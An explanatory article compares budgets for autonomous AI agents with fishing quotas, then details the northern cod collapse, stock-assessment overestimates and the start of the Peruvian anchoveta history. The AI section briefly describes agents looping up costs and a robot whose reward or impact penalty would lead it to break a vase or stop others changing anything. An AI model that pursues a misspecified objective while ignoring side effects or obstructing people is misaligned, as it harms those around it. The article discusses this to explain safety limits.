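# Impact and resource budgets for autonomous AI agents: what fishing quotas teach about setting limits under uncertainty

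## What a budget for an AI agent is, and how a fishing quota is calculated

A budget for an AI agent is a limit, set before the agent starts work, on what it may consume, how many changes it may make, or how far it may alter the world outside its task. An AI agent here means a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps and carries them out with tools, such as by searching the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. Some agents work for hours or days with nobody watching each step, and the people who deploy them use budgets to limit what can go wrong in that time.

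A fishing quota is a similar limit. It is the total catch that a government or an international commission allows from one stock (a single population of fish) in one season. Official documents often call it the total allowable catch. Fishery managers have used such limits for about a century.

The main difficulty in setting either a fishing quota or an agent's budget is that someone must choose the limit before seeing its effects, with at best a rough model of what they will be. A limit that is too low wastes fish or useful work, and one that is too high may do no visible harm for a long time. Fisheries at least have a simple mathematical model that connects the limit to its consequences, and a long record of what happened when managers relied on it.

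### Resource, action and impact budgets

A resource budget limits how much money, computing time, steps or tokens an agent can use. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes what can happen without a budget. In late 2025 an engineering team deployed four agents to do research together. Two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the bill came to $47,000. Ye and Tan propose a separate limit for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and five dollars. The agent must stop when it runs out of any one resource, even if it has plenty of the others left.

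*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, uses the everyday example of an agent that writes a market overview. The agent can search the web, is told to keep researching until it is confident, and has a spending cap of ten cents. The platform compares cost with the cap only between requests to the model, so a request that takes the cost over the cap still finishes. The session stopped at 12 cents, after eleven tool calls and before the agent had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to five dollars, and the agent finished the job for $1.83.

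Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the documentation for a softer limit that the model can see but may overrun, advises developers to choose a budget by running a sample of tasks without one, recording what each task consumes, and starting from the 99th percentile. This is a sensible way to estimate how much a task needs, but not how much harm it could do, since an agent can do a great deal of damage for a few cents.

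An action budget limits how many changes of a given kind an agent may make, in total or per unit of time. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026), Malhotra, an engineer at Anthropic, describes an hourly cap on deletions in a computing cluster, set separately for each kind of resource and each namespace (a walled-off part of the cluster). The agent needs no approval for deletions within this allowance, which refills over time, and the system refuses any beyond it. Deletions are easy to count, but the count is a crude measure of harm, because losing ten temporary files may matter less than losing one unfinished job that nobody has backed up. Malhotra partly accounts for this by suggesting a larger allowance in the agent's own namespace than in a shared one.

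An impact budget limits a measure of how much an agent's actions change the world beyond its task. The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the robot will probably knock it over because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases but cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. One remedy discussed in the paper is to give the agent a limited "budget" of impact, so that any disruption counts against the budget, whether or not the designer listed it.

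Impact is hard to measure. If the measure is the difference between the room now and the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop everyone else from changing anything. If the measure compares the room with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, someone has to define "nothing", and a robot that suddenly stops moving while holding a heavy box can do harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) treats defining impact as the first challenge of the approach and sketches one answer, which is to describe the world by a huge number of well-chosen variables and require that an action barely change them. A second challenge is that an agent with almost no impact does almost no useful work. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still considers such measures applicable only to relatively simple settings like grid worlds (small simulated boards of squares), because the measures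 depend on observing the state of the environment and real environments are too open-ended for that.

Anyone who deploys an agent today can readily cap tokens or deletions, but has to hope that harm stays roughly in proportion to them. Similarly, a fishing quota limits the tonnes landed, which inspectors can weigh at the dock, while managers want to protect the stock still in the water. They need a model to relate the two.

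### The logistic model

*Scientific Advice on Catch Levels* (Gulland and Boerema, 1973) explains the reasoning. A fish population reduced by fishing tends to grow back. It adds little each year when it is very small, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is close to the largest size its surroundings can support. It adds the most at some size in between. If the fleet catches exactly what the population adds each year, the population stays the same size and the catch can continue indefinitely. That catch is the sustainable yield for a stock of that size, and the maximum sustainable yield is the largest such catch across all possible stock sizes.

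The usual equation goes back to Pierre Verhulst's work on population growth in 1838. Pauly and Froese (2020), in *MSY needs no epitaph*, credit the American biologist M. B. Schaefer with the fishery version of 1954. It has three quantities. B is the weight of the living stock, in tonnes. K is the carrying capacity, the weight at which an unfished stock levels off. The growth rate r is the proportion by which a very small stock would grow in a year, when crowding is no constraint. Then

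growth in one year = rB(1 − B/K)

The factor in brackets represents the effect of crowding. It is close to 1 when the stock is small and falls to zero when B equals K, so growth stops.

The growth can be written as rB − rB²/K, and its slope with respect to B is r − 2rB/K. Growth is greatest where the slope is zero, at B = K/2. There it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4, which is the maximum sustainable yield in this model. The stock can sustain that yield only at half its unfished size, so a manager who follows the formula intends to fish it down to that level.

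With fishing included, the stock changes from year to year by a simple sum:

next year's stock = B + rB(1 − B/K) − catch

### The same error under two rules

Suppose an unfished stock has K = 1,000,000 t and r = 0.4. Its true maximum sustainable yield is 0.4 × 1,000,000 / 4 = 100,000 t a year, but scientists overestimate it by 25%, and managers set a fixed quota of 125,000 t a year.

| Year | Stock at start (t) | Growth (t) | Catch (t) | Change in stock (t) |
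|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 125,000 | −125,000 |
| 2 | 875,000 | 44,000 | 125,000 | −81,000 |
| 5 | 687,000 | 86,000 | 125,000 | −39,000 |
| 8 | 584,000 | 97,000 | 125,000 | −28,000 |
| 11 | 505,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 | −25,000 |
| 14 | 429,000 | 98,000 | 125,000 | −27,000 |
| 17 | 341,000 | 90,000 | 125,000 | −35,000 |
| 20 | 219,000 | 69,000 | 125,000 | −56,000 |
| 22 | 93,000 | 34,000 | 125,000 | −91,000 |
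| 23 | 1,200 | 500 | quota out of reach | stock gone |

The middle years of the table are dangerous because the stock appears to be settling at its target when it is heading for collapse. The yearly loss shrinks from 125,000 t to about 25,000 t in year 11, so a plot of the stock over that decade shows a steep fall flattening out, almost exactly at the planned level of about 500,000 t. The loss stops shrinking because growth has reached its peak, which is still 25,000 t less than the catch. From year 8 to year 14 the annual loss stays between 25,000 and 28,000 t. After that, the shrinking stock adds less each year, the annual loss increases, and the stock is gone in year 23.

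Gulland and Boerema describe this mechanism in general terms. When a stock is below the size that gives the maximum yield, a catch slightly above its growth opens a gap between the two that widens at an accelerating rate. They credit Y. Fukuda with the point that a decline can begin even when the estimate is exactly right. If the quota is the correct 100,000 t and the stock is 500,000 t, one poor breeding year can reduce the stock to 450,000 t. Growth in the next year is then 99,000 t, but the fleet still takes 100,000 t, so the stock begins to decline, and a fixed quota does nothing to reverse this.

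The 25% error that destroyed the fishery under a fixed quota would reduce the catch only slightly under a fixed harvest rate. A harvest rate is the share of the stock that the fleet catches in a year, so when the rate is fixed, the quota in tonnes rises and falls with the stock. If the rate is h, the stock settles where growth equals catch, so that rB(1 − B/K) = hB, which gives B = K(1 − h/r). The yield is largest when h = r/2, here 0.20. If the managers choose 0.25 instead, the stock settles at 375,000 t and yields 93,750 t a year indefinitely, about 6% less than the maximum.

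Unlike a fixed quota, a quota set as a fraction of the stock falls as the stock does. At a rate of 0.25, the first year's catch is 250,000 t, twice the fixed quota that destroys the stock, but the catch drops to 187,500 t in the second year and about 159,000 t in the third. It keeps falling until the stock's growth can match it. Fishermen have to accept a shrinking quota for years, and this drawback is one reason a constant figure is attractive.

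A fixed quota set 25% too low, at 75,000 t, leaves the stock at 750,000 t and gives up a quarter of the possible catch. A harvest rate set 25% too low, at 0.15, leaves 625,000 t in the sea and yields 93,750 t, the same catch as a rate set 25% too high. In this model, the direction of the error doesn't affect the long-run catch under a fixed harvest rate. It does matter under a fixed quota, because a quota that is too low reduces the catch each year, while one that is too high eventually destroys the stock.

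The calculations so far use the true size of the stock, which managers do not know. They apply the harvest rate to a stock assessment, a statistical estimate of the stock's size and how fast it reproduces. Suppose that the assessment overestimates the stock by 50%, on top of the error in the rate. The managers then allow a catch of 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 of the real stock. The stock sinks towards 62,500 t, about 6% of its unfished size, and the yield towards 23,400 t. For the first seven years the fleet lands more than 100,000 t each year, so the catch figures look excellent while the stock declines.

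In all these cases, if the fleet takes e times the best share of the stock, the stock settles at K(1 − e/2) and the yield is e(2 − e) times the maximum. At e = 1.25 the yield is 94% of the maximum, and at e = 1.875, which is the two errors multiplied together, it is 23%. At e = 2 the stock dwindles to nothing. In this model, a fixed harvest rate therefore tolerates overestimates below a combined factor of two, while a fixed quota at the estimated maximum tolerates none. Because errors multiply, two moderate ones can come close to that limit, so the accuracy of the estimates matters as well as the type of rule. Real assessments have overestimated stocks by enough to matter, as those for the cod off Newfoundland did in the 1980s.

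Fixed quotas also look risky in simulations with less simplified assumptions. *Modelling parameter uncertainty reveals bushmeat yields versus survival trade-offs in heavily-hunted duiker* simulates the hunting of small African antelopes and treats the population's parameters as uncertain instead of assuming that the manager knows them. For two of the species, fixed quotas at or just above the level of maximum yield carried a risk of extinction of about 50 to 60% after the first five years. For blue duiker, a more cautious quota of one animal per square kilometre a year improved survival but meant forgoing 67% of the maximum yield.

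### What the model leaves out

The values of r and K are hard to estimate because a manager who holds the stock steady observes only one stock size and one rate of growth. That gives one equation with two unknowns, which many pairs of r and K fit equally well. To tell the pairs apart, the manager needs to observe the stock at very different sizes. This means fishing it down hard or closing the fishery for years, and few fleets will agree to either just to improve the estimates.

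The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Pauly and Froese describe a later family of models with an extra parameter that moves the peak. If that parameter is set low enough, the maximum yield appears to come from a stock at only 12% of carrying capacity. They object that nothing in biology supports the parameter, and that managers who prefer a heavier catch can use it to make a depleted stock look healthy. They note that several major fishing countries adopted 30 to 40% of carrying capacity as the stock level that produces the maximum yield, compared with 50% in Schaefer's original model.

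Time lags are a separate problem, because the simple equation makes growth depend only on the current stock. Gulland and Boerema work through an example with Antarctic fin whales, using round numbers close to the estimates of the time. The population falls from 120,000 in 1960 to 70,000 in 1965. Whales that join the hunted stock in 1965 were born five years earlier to a much larger population, so whalers could take 6,800 that year without changing the size of the stock. By 1970, they could take only 2,800 without reducing it. Someone who checked in 1965 would have found that a quota of 6,800 was not reducing the stock, even though it was more than twice what the population could sustain.

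For many fish, the larger disturbance is chance variation in breeding. Some years produce huge numbers of young and others almost none, and after a run of bad years a stock may shrink even if fishing nearly stops. Scientists often cannot tell how far the number of young depends on the number of adults. Gulland and Boerema use an invented stock to show how this uncertainty affects the recommended catch. For the same goal, the best catch for the coming season is 110,000 t if the supply of young fish is constant, 84,000 t if it depends moderately on the number of adults, and 59,000 t if it depends strongly. They conclude that quotas derived from a chosen harvest rate are a better guide for such stocks than a quota meant only to keep the stock at its current size, but the choice of rate still depends on a relationship that nobody has measured well.

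A constant harvest rate is also not always the best rule in theory. If the logistic model is exactly right, the largest long-run catch comes from a constant escapement rule, under which the fleet takes everything above K/2 and nothing when the stock is below it. However, this rule may close a fishery for several seasons in a row. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared the two rules on simulated fisheries. Constant escapement did considerably better with a single species and random fluctuations, but the constant harvest rate did significantly better with three interacting species, two of them fished. A flexible policy trained by trial and error on the simulation beat both rules in the three-species case. The ranking of the rules therefore depended on which model was true, which a manager does not know.

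### How maximum sustainable yield became the official goal

Tsikliras and Froese (2019) trace the idea to the Russian scientist F. I. Baranov in 1918, and its mathematical form to the 1930s. Its political use began before Schaefer's equations existed. In 1949 Wilbert Chapman, a fish biologist then at the US State Department, published a hump-shaped curve of sustainable catch against fishing effort in one of the department's periodicals. According to Pauly and Froese, the shape had no theoretical basis. The left side of the hump, where fishing was "inadequate", matched the tuna off Central and South America that American boats wanted to catch. The right side, where fishing was "excessive", matched the Alaskan salmon that Japanese boats wanted to catch.

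Finley and Oreskes (2013), in *Maximum sustained yield*, argue that this was deliberate. On their account, the State Department used the concept as a tool of foreign policy between 1949 and 1958, because officials feared that countries that could restrict fishing off their coasts might also restrict the passage of ships. An international conference in Rome voted in 1955 to make maximum sustainable yield the aim of fishery management. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea made it part of international law in 1982.

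By then, the Canadian fishery biologist P. A. Larkin had already published *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield* (1977), and many scientists came to agree that a better understanding of ecological and human systems had made the concept outdated. One objection, which the British scientist Sidney Holt made for decades, is that the maximum yield for a given stock depends on the size at which the nets start to catch fish, so there is no single figure to find. Another is that species eat one another, so a fleet cannot take the maximum from both a predator and its prey at the same time.

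Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) remained a goal of fisheries management after the epitaph for it was published. When Kell and Fromentin wrote *The Illusion of MSY* (2006), the European Union had just committed to bringing its stocks, by 2015, to levels that can produce MSY. Tsikliras and Froese report that the vast majority of regional management bodies have adopted the concept.

Pauly and Froese think that Larkin rejected maximum sustainable yield too soon. They once shared his low opinion of it, but changed their minds after fitting Schaefer's model to hundreds of stocks with newer statistical methods. In their view, the failures came from misuse. For orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that gathers around underwater mountains, managers calculated a single maximum for several unconnected populations combined, and many of the spawning gatherings collapsed. The more general misuse was to treat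 the maximum as a target. A manager who successfully aims for the stock size that gives the maximum yield will still find the stock below that size about half the time. Pauly and Froese would have managers treat that size as a limit and keep the stock well above it, at around 60% of its unfished size. They write that most fisheries scientists now accept this interpretation in principle, and that much of the relevant law reflects it. How large a safety margin it requires is a separate question.

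## Northern cod: a quota taken from an estimate that was too high

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Canada took control of most of their range in 1977 and from then on aimed for a low, fixed harvest rate, a kind of rule that can work despite moderate errors in the logistic model. Fifteen years later the stock had collapsed and the government closed the fishery. Scientists had applied the low rate to a stock estimate that was much too high, so the fleet took a far larger share of the fish than the policy allowed.

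### The target rate and the actual rate

European factory trawlers began fishing the stock heavily in the 1960s. According to Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website based at the University of Washington, the catch peaked at 810,000 t in 1968, about three times the yearly average of the 1950s, and had dropped below 140,000 t by 1978. International quotas began in the early 1970s but did little to slow the decline. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, explains that the quotas were well above what the fleets managed to catch.

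Fishery scientists usually express a harvest rate as fishing mortality, or F, which measures how fast fishing removes fish. If fish die of natural causes at a rate of 0.2, as scientists commonly assume, an F of 0.20 removes about 16% of the fish in a year and an F of 1.0 removes about 58%. In the mid-1970s, F for adult northern cod was close to 1.0.

In 1975 scientific advisers recommended a lower target, F0.1. It is found from a curve that shows how much weight an average young cod will eventually add to the catch at each value of F. The curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, because heavier fishing catches more cod before they have grown. F0.1 is the value of F at which the slope has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, so fishing harder adds very little to the catch. For northern cod it was about 0.20. After 1977 Canada cut the foreign fleets' share and aimed lower, at 0.16,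 to rebuild the spawning stock to between 1.2 and 1.8 million tonnes. By 1983 scientists thought the stock had reached that range, and the target went up to F0.1.

| Years | Target F | Quota or catch | What later estimates showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–76 | rate for the largest yield per fish | catches well below the quotas | F close to 1.0 |
| 1977–83 | 0.16 | catch of 140,000 t in 1978, at least 230,000 t from 1982 | stock growing, to about 2.5 times its mid-1970s low by 1984 |
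| 1984–87 | 0.20 | catches of 230,000 to 266,000 t | in 1986, a stock of 0.9 million t instead of 1.5 million, and F of about 0.35 |
| 1988 | 0.20 | quota of 266,000 t | scientists recognised the overestimate that autumn |
| 1989 | 0.20 | quota of 235,000 t, catch of about 250,000 t | 125,000 t at the target rate; F of about 0.45 |

In 1987, assessors estimated that cod aged four and over had weighed about 1.5 million tonnes in 1986, and that fishing mortality (F) had been 0.21, almost exactly on target. By 1990 they had cut the 1986 weight estimate by about 40%. The 1986 landings figure had not changed, so the fleet must have taken the same catch from a smaller population, which raises F for that year to roughly 0.21 / 0.6 = 0.35.

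By early 1989 the scientists had confirmed the error. At the target rate, the catch for that year should have been 125,000 t, less than half the 1988 quota. The government set a quota of 235,000 t, which scientists expected to keep the stock from shrinking that year. In effect, it dropped the harvest rate rule in the first year that the rule required a painful cut, and replaced it with the kind of quota that Gulland and Boerema had judged a poorer guide. Taking 250,000 t from a stock that yields 125,000 t at an F of 0.20 requires an F of about 0.45.

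The government closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work. Officials first expected the closure to last two years (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021, *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada*).

### How scientists reconstructed the stock

Nobody can count cod directly, so the Canadian estimates were calculated from the catch. *Consistency of Some Northwest Atlantic Groundfish Stock Assessments* (Sinclair, Gascon and colleagues, 1990) describes the method. Scientists sample the landings and determine the age of the sampled fish to estimate how many cod of each age the fleet caught each year. They then follow each cohort, which is all the fish born in one year. If they know how many of the cohort are still alive, they can add back the fish caught in the last year, allow for natural deaths, and get the number alive a year ago. They repeat this step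 for each earlier year.

With natural mortality at 0.2, a common version of the calculation is

number at start of year = survivors × e^0.2 + catch × e^0.1

The first term adds back the fish that died naturally over the year. The second corrects the catch for only half a year of natural deaths, because the formula treats the whole catch as taken at mid-year. The table applies the formula to an invented cohort with 10 million survivors, first using the true number and then a mistaken guess of 20 million.

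| Age | Catch (millions) | Alive at start of year, 10 million survivors (millions) | Alive at start of year, 20 million survivors (millions) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 227 | 14% |
| 6 | 30 | 127 | 150 | 17% |
| 7 | 20 | 77 | 95 | 24% |
| 8 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 33% |
| 9 | 10 | 23 | 35 | 52% |
| Survivors | | 10 | 20 | 100% |

As the calculation goes further back, recorded catch makes up more of the total and the guess matters less. An error of 100% in the present shrinks to 14% five years earlier, but the quota depends on the present estimate. The error shrinks this quickly only where fishing is heavy, because in a lightly fished stock the recorded catch is a small part of the total.

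Scientists choose the number of survivors that makes the reconstructed history best match an independent index of abundance. For northern cod they had two indices, the catch of a research vessel that trawled the area each year and the catch rate of commercial trawlers. Baird and colleagues report that the research survey always pointed to a smaller stock than the commercial catch rate did. The assessors usually chose a figure about midway between the two, although they had no grounds for any particular weighting. They also judged the fit by several statistical criteria, each of which favoured a different answer, and did not always use the same ones each year.

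In 1986 the survey result jumped. The assessors knew that the cod population could not have grown so much in a year, but they had reason to distrust the low results of the previous two surveys. The water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, which might have kept cod away from the survey area, and the same surveys had found fewer flatfish of species that boats hardly fished. So they decided that the earlier results were too low and gave the 1986 survey a lot of weight. Later analysis suggested that the 1984 and 1985 figures were indeed too low, but that the 1986 figure was too high by a much larger amount.

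### Why catch rates stayed high

Catch per hour of trawling measures how densely fish are packed where the boats are, and skippers go where they expect to find fish. The offshore fleet worked mostly in winter, when cod gather to spawn. If a stock falls by half and the remaining fish crowd into half the area, a trawler that finds them catches as much per hour as before. Better equipment and more experienced crews can also hide a decline, because a boat that becomes twice as good at catching cod will catch as much per hour from half the stock.

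The commercial catch rate for northern cod more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues attribute part of that rise to the fleet becoming more efficient, and by 1990 the assessors had dropped the first five years of the series. Sinclair and colleagues tested how much the choice of index mattered by running the cod assessment with catch rates and the research survey separately. With catch rates alone, the estimates of fishing mortality made at the time were 40 to 70% lower than those made later with more data. With the survey alone, they were 30 to 40% too high for 1983 to 1985, which would have led to smaller quotas.

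Inshore fishermen used traps, gillnets and lines, and their catches depended largely on whether cod came to them. Jake Rice, who began studying northern cod for the government in 1982, told Sustainable Fisheries UW that the first warnings came in the assessments of 1985 and 1986. The offshore catch was rising sharply while inshore crews had some of their worst summers in a generation. By 1990 scientists were surer of the decline but still could not explain it.

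### Retrospective error

The retrospective error is the gap between an estimate made at the time and the estimate that later data give for the same year. If these errors were random, about half of the old estimates would turn out too high and half too low. In 1986 the committee that advised on Canada's Atlantic fish stocks formed a working group to check past estimates, and the group found that the yearly assessments of several stocks had been too optimistic. Because the assessors of each stock had used their own methods, the group could not tell whether the methods had caused the errors. This led to a standard procedure, ADAPT, which estimates the survivors by minimising the mismatch with the indices and leaves less to judgement.

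At a workshop in Halifax in February 1989, scientists applied ADAPT to seven stocks of cod and haddock. They ran each assessment with all the data, then repeatedly removed the latest year and ran it again to recreate what assessors would have concluded in each earlier year. More than three quarters of the estimates from the shortened data were higher than those from the full data. For the latest year in each run, the estimates ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 times the full-data estimate, and the middle half were between 1.0 and 1.8 times. After three more years of data, half of the estimates for the older fish were within 10% of the full-data estimate.

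Estimates of northern cod were also biased upward, but their retrospective errors were among the smallest of the seven stocks. Even so, the stock soon suffered one of the best-known collapses in fisheries.

The workshop also simulated possible causes. Misreported catches produced the same one-sided error when fishing mortality was rising or falling, and so did a wrong value for natural mortality. Both causes are plausible for cod, because crews throw some fish overboard without recording them and natural mortality was an assumed number.

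### The dispute over causes

Soon after the collapse, some fisheries scientists concluded that optimistic assessments had led directly to quotas that were too high and, long before that, had encouraged investment in boats and plants that the stock could not support. Schijns and colleagues point out that after 1977 Canada subsidised a national fleet, which continued the overfishing that foreign boats had begun. The scientists writing soon after the collapse also warned against relying on commercial catch rates and argued that target harvest rates should be lower when the stock estimate is uncertain. They suggested closing large areas to fishing, so that boats could reach only part of the stock however wrong the estimate was.

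Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the historical stock from research surveys alone and tried several mathematical relationships between catch rate and stock size. He found that using commercial catch rates had contributed to the overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed relationship between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This fits the history of the 1987 assessment, in which a misleading research survey caused much of the error. Surveys are still the safer index, but a single bad year can distort a short series.

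Rice recalls that officials and scientists considered foreign overfishing, seals, discarded fish and underreported catches in turn as possible causes. Patrols ruled out foreign boats as the main cause. Discarding is harder to rule out because fish thrown overboard leave no record.

The strongest alternative to overfishing as an explanation for the cod collapse is environmental change. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) links the collapse of the whole ecosystem in the late 1980s and early 1990s to both extreme cold and overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. In the department's current model, cod's natural mortality was below 0.4 before the collapse and peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994, a rate at which fewer than one cod in ten survives a year even without fishing. That estimate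 may be too high, because a model of this kind may count unrecorded catches as natural deaths. Still, mortality this high could explain why the stock fell so fast at the end and why it did not recover after two years without fishing.

But cold water can't explain why fishing mortality was about twice the target in 1989. By then the scientists had corrected most of the overestimate, and the government chose a quota nearly double what its own policy implied. So the fleet entered the cold years fishing a depleted stock at a rate that left little margin for bad conditions. It remains unsettled how much each cause contributed to the final collapse.

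### Whether cod was an exception

Evidence from other fisheries suggests that the northern cod overestimate was not unusual. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) examined 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. For each stock, it compared the estimate managers had received for what was then the latest year with the most recent estimate for that same year. The old estimates were too high for 66% of the stocks. The average overestimate was only 11.5%, but 17% of the old estimates were at least one and a half times the later value.

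The errors were largest for collapsed stocks, where they do the most harm. Edgar and colleagues measured each stock as a fraction of its largest recorded size and counted it as overfished below 40% and collapsed below 10%. With 14 years of hindsight, the estimates for collapsed stocks were about twice as high as they should have been, while those for stocks in good condition were about a fifth too low. The sorting could have produced some of this pattern, since a stock whose estimate falls in the latest assessment is more likely to be counted as overfished. But the results changed little when Edgar and colleagues sorted stocks by their state five years earlier.

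Overestimates of this kind also produce what they call phantom recoveries. For example, a depleted stock might stay at 100,000 t for ten years. The assessment gets the early years about right, for the reason shown in the cohort table, but puts the latest year at 130,000 t. On a graph, the stock appears to be growing. The next assessment corrects that year but overestimates the new latest year, so the apparent recovery moves forward a year each time. A manager who sees such a graph is likely to raise the quota when it should be cut.

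Edgar and colleagues then adjusted each stock's assessment, assuming that today's assessments are as biased as past ones were. This raised the number of collapsed stocks from the 13 shown in current assessments to 24. The result is a projection from past errors and involves few stocks, but they found no sign that assessments had become less biased over time.

Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, blame the standard assessment models, which can have more than 40 parameters. Modellers often fill in the unknown ones with values that have worked before. Froese and Pauly say the main fault is that these models overestimate how many young fish depleted stocks will produce, so they predict recoveries that don't happen. They cite a comparison on nearly 100 stocks in which Schaefer's two-parameter model matched the observed catches better than a widely used complex one. Froese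 took part in that comparison, and both have long defended the simple model. Whichever model is used, they advise managers to use the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval instead of the middle when the estimate is in serious doubt.

Other fisheries scientists objected. In an article excerpted by Saving Seafood (2024), Ray Hilborn of the University of Washington replied that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them. He thinks it is a larger problem that nobody assesses roughly half of the world's stocks. Steven Cadrin of the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth called the findings "invalid", partly because Edgar and colleagues treated the newest assessments as the truth when those may be just as wrong.

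Cadrin's objection casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the general finding. If new assessments were merely as noisy as old ones, they should revise estimates up about as often as down, but for overfished stocks the revisions are mostly downward. The objection is still a good reason not to trust any single revision, as the recent assessments of northern cod show.

### The reopening

The moratorium lasted 32 years. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of about 18,900 t, then raised the quota to 38,000 t in 2025 and to 59,000 t on 12 June 2026.

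Canada sorts its fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. The upper boundary of the critical zone is the limit reference point, the stock size below which managers hold that fishing must be cut sharply or stopped. For northern cod, this limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s until 2023, when scientists replaced it with 40% of the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield in a new model. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on the figures for 2021. The old and new models both put the spawning stock at around 400,000 t, which was 52% of the old limit but 116% of the new one.

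Rice defends the change, arguing that the ocean has become less productive and the old target was out of reach. Oceana Canada, a conservation group, disagrees. In *Moving the Benchmark Won’t Rebuild Northern Cod*, it puts the old limit at around 790,000 t and points out that today's stock would still be in the critical zone under that limit. The new limit has also kept falling as new data lower the model's estimate of the stock size that gives the maximum yield. Based on ratios published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, it was roughly 285,000 t in the 2024 assessment and 240,000 t in the 2026 assessment. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has improved more with each assessment than the change in the amount of fish justifies.

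The estimates have changed substantially in two years. The table combines the 2024 assessment with Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) and the assessment that followed it.

| Spawning stock in | 2024 assessment (t) | 2025 assessment (t) | 2026 assessment (t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | 541,000 | 284,000 |
| 2023 | | 496,000 | 291,000 |
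| 2024 | 342,000 | 444,000 | 338,000 |
| 2025 | | 524,000 | 449,000 |
| 2026 | | | 542,000 |

The 2025 assessment showed that the stock had hardly changed since 2022, while the 2026 assessment shows that it nearly doubled. Their 95% confidence intervals for 2022 do not overlap. Yet when the scientists checked for retrospective error in 2025, they concluded that their model was underestimating the stock. The problem came from the tag data. Fishermen returned fewer tags than expected even as catches rose, which made fishing look lighter and conflicted with the survey and catch data. The estimates became more stable when the scientists left out the tag data from 2020 onwards, but nobody yet knows why fewer tags were returned.

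The outlook was poor when the government doubled the quota in 2025. With total removals of about 42,600 t, close to what the government then authorised, the department projected a 71% chance that the stock would shrink by 2028 and a 27% chance that it would fall below its limit. Even with no fishing, the chances were 59% and 15%. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) justified the increase on the grounds that the stock had been generally stable since 2017 and stood higher relative to its limit.

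The projections for the 2026 increase are much better. With total removals of about 64,300 t, the stock has a projected 44% chance of declining by 2029 and a 5% chance of falling below the limit. Supporters of the increase also stress that the government can reverse course quickly because scientists assess the stock every year. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor (2026), says its members had reported signs of rebuilding for years. Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University, says current catches are 5 to 7% of the stock, compared with a widely accepted standard of about 20%, and does not expect the new quota to harm the stock (Forward, 2026, *In cod we trust*).

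Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, had asked the government to keep total removals at 42,867 t until the stock had grown for longer. That would have reduced the chance of decline to 36%. The group also worries about the recreational catch, which nobody fully monitors and the government had just allowed seven days a week. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts the new total, including foreign and recreational catches, at more than 65,000 t, and objects that cod still have too little capelin to eat.

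The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12%, which is roughly 65,000 t divided by a spawning stock of 542,000 t. The real rate would reach Eddy's 20% if the stock estimate were about two thirds too high. The 2025 assessment's estimate for 2022 was 90% higher than the estimate that replaced it a year later. If the 2026 estimate is too high by the same proportion, the real harvest rate under the new quota will be about 23%.

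## Peruvian anchoveta: an average yield and a changing ocean

Canadian scientists misjudged how many cod were in the sea. With Peruvian anchoveta, a small anchovy, the harder problem was estimating how much the stock could produce, because that changes with ocean conditions. Scientists calculated a sustainable catch for average conditions, and the government based its quotas on it. In 1972 conditions were far from average, and the largest fishery in the world collapsed.

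Anchoveta are abundant off Peru because steady winds push the surface water away from the coast and cold water full of nutrients rises to replace it. Plankton grow on the nutrients, and anchoveta eat the plankton. Every few years, during El Niño, the winds weaken, warm water spreads along the coast and the plankton largely disappear. Few anchoveta live beyond three years, so the stock depends heavily on recruitment, the number of young fish that join it each year.

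### Growth of the fleet

Clark, in *The Lessons of the Peruvian Anchoveta Fishery*, traces the industry to canneries that exported tuna and bonito during the Second World War. When foreign demand fell after the war, some owners kept their idle plants busy by grinding anchoveta into fishmeal, which farmers feed to poultry and livestock. The catch doubled every year, from 100,000 tonnes in 1955 to 3.3 million tonnes in 1960. That year, Peru set up a marine research institute, now called Imarpe, with help from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

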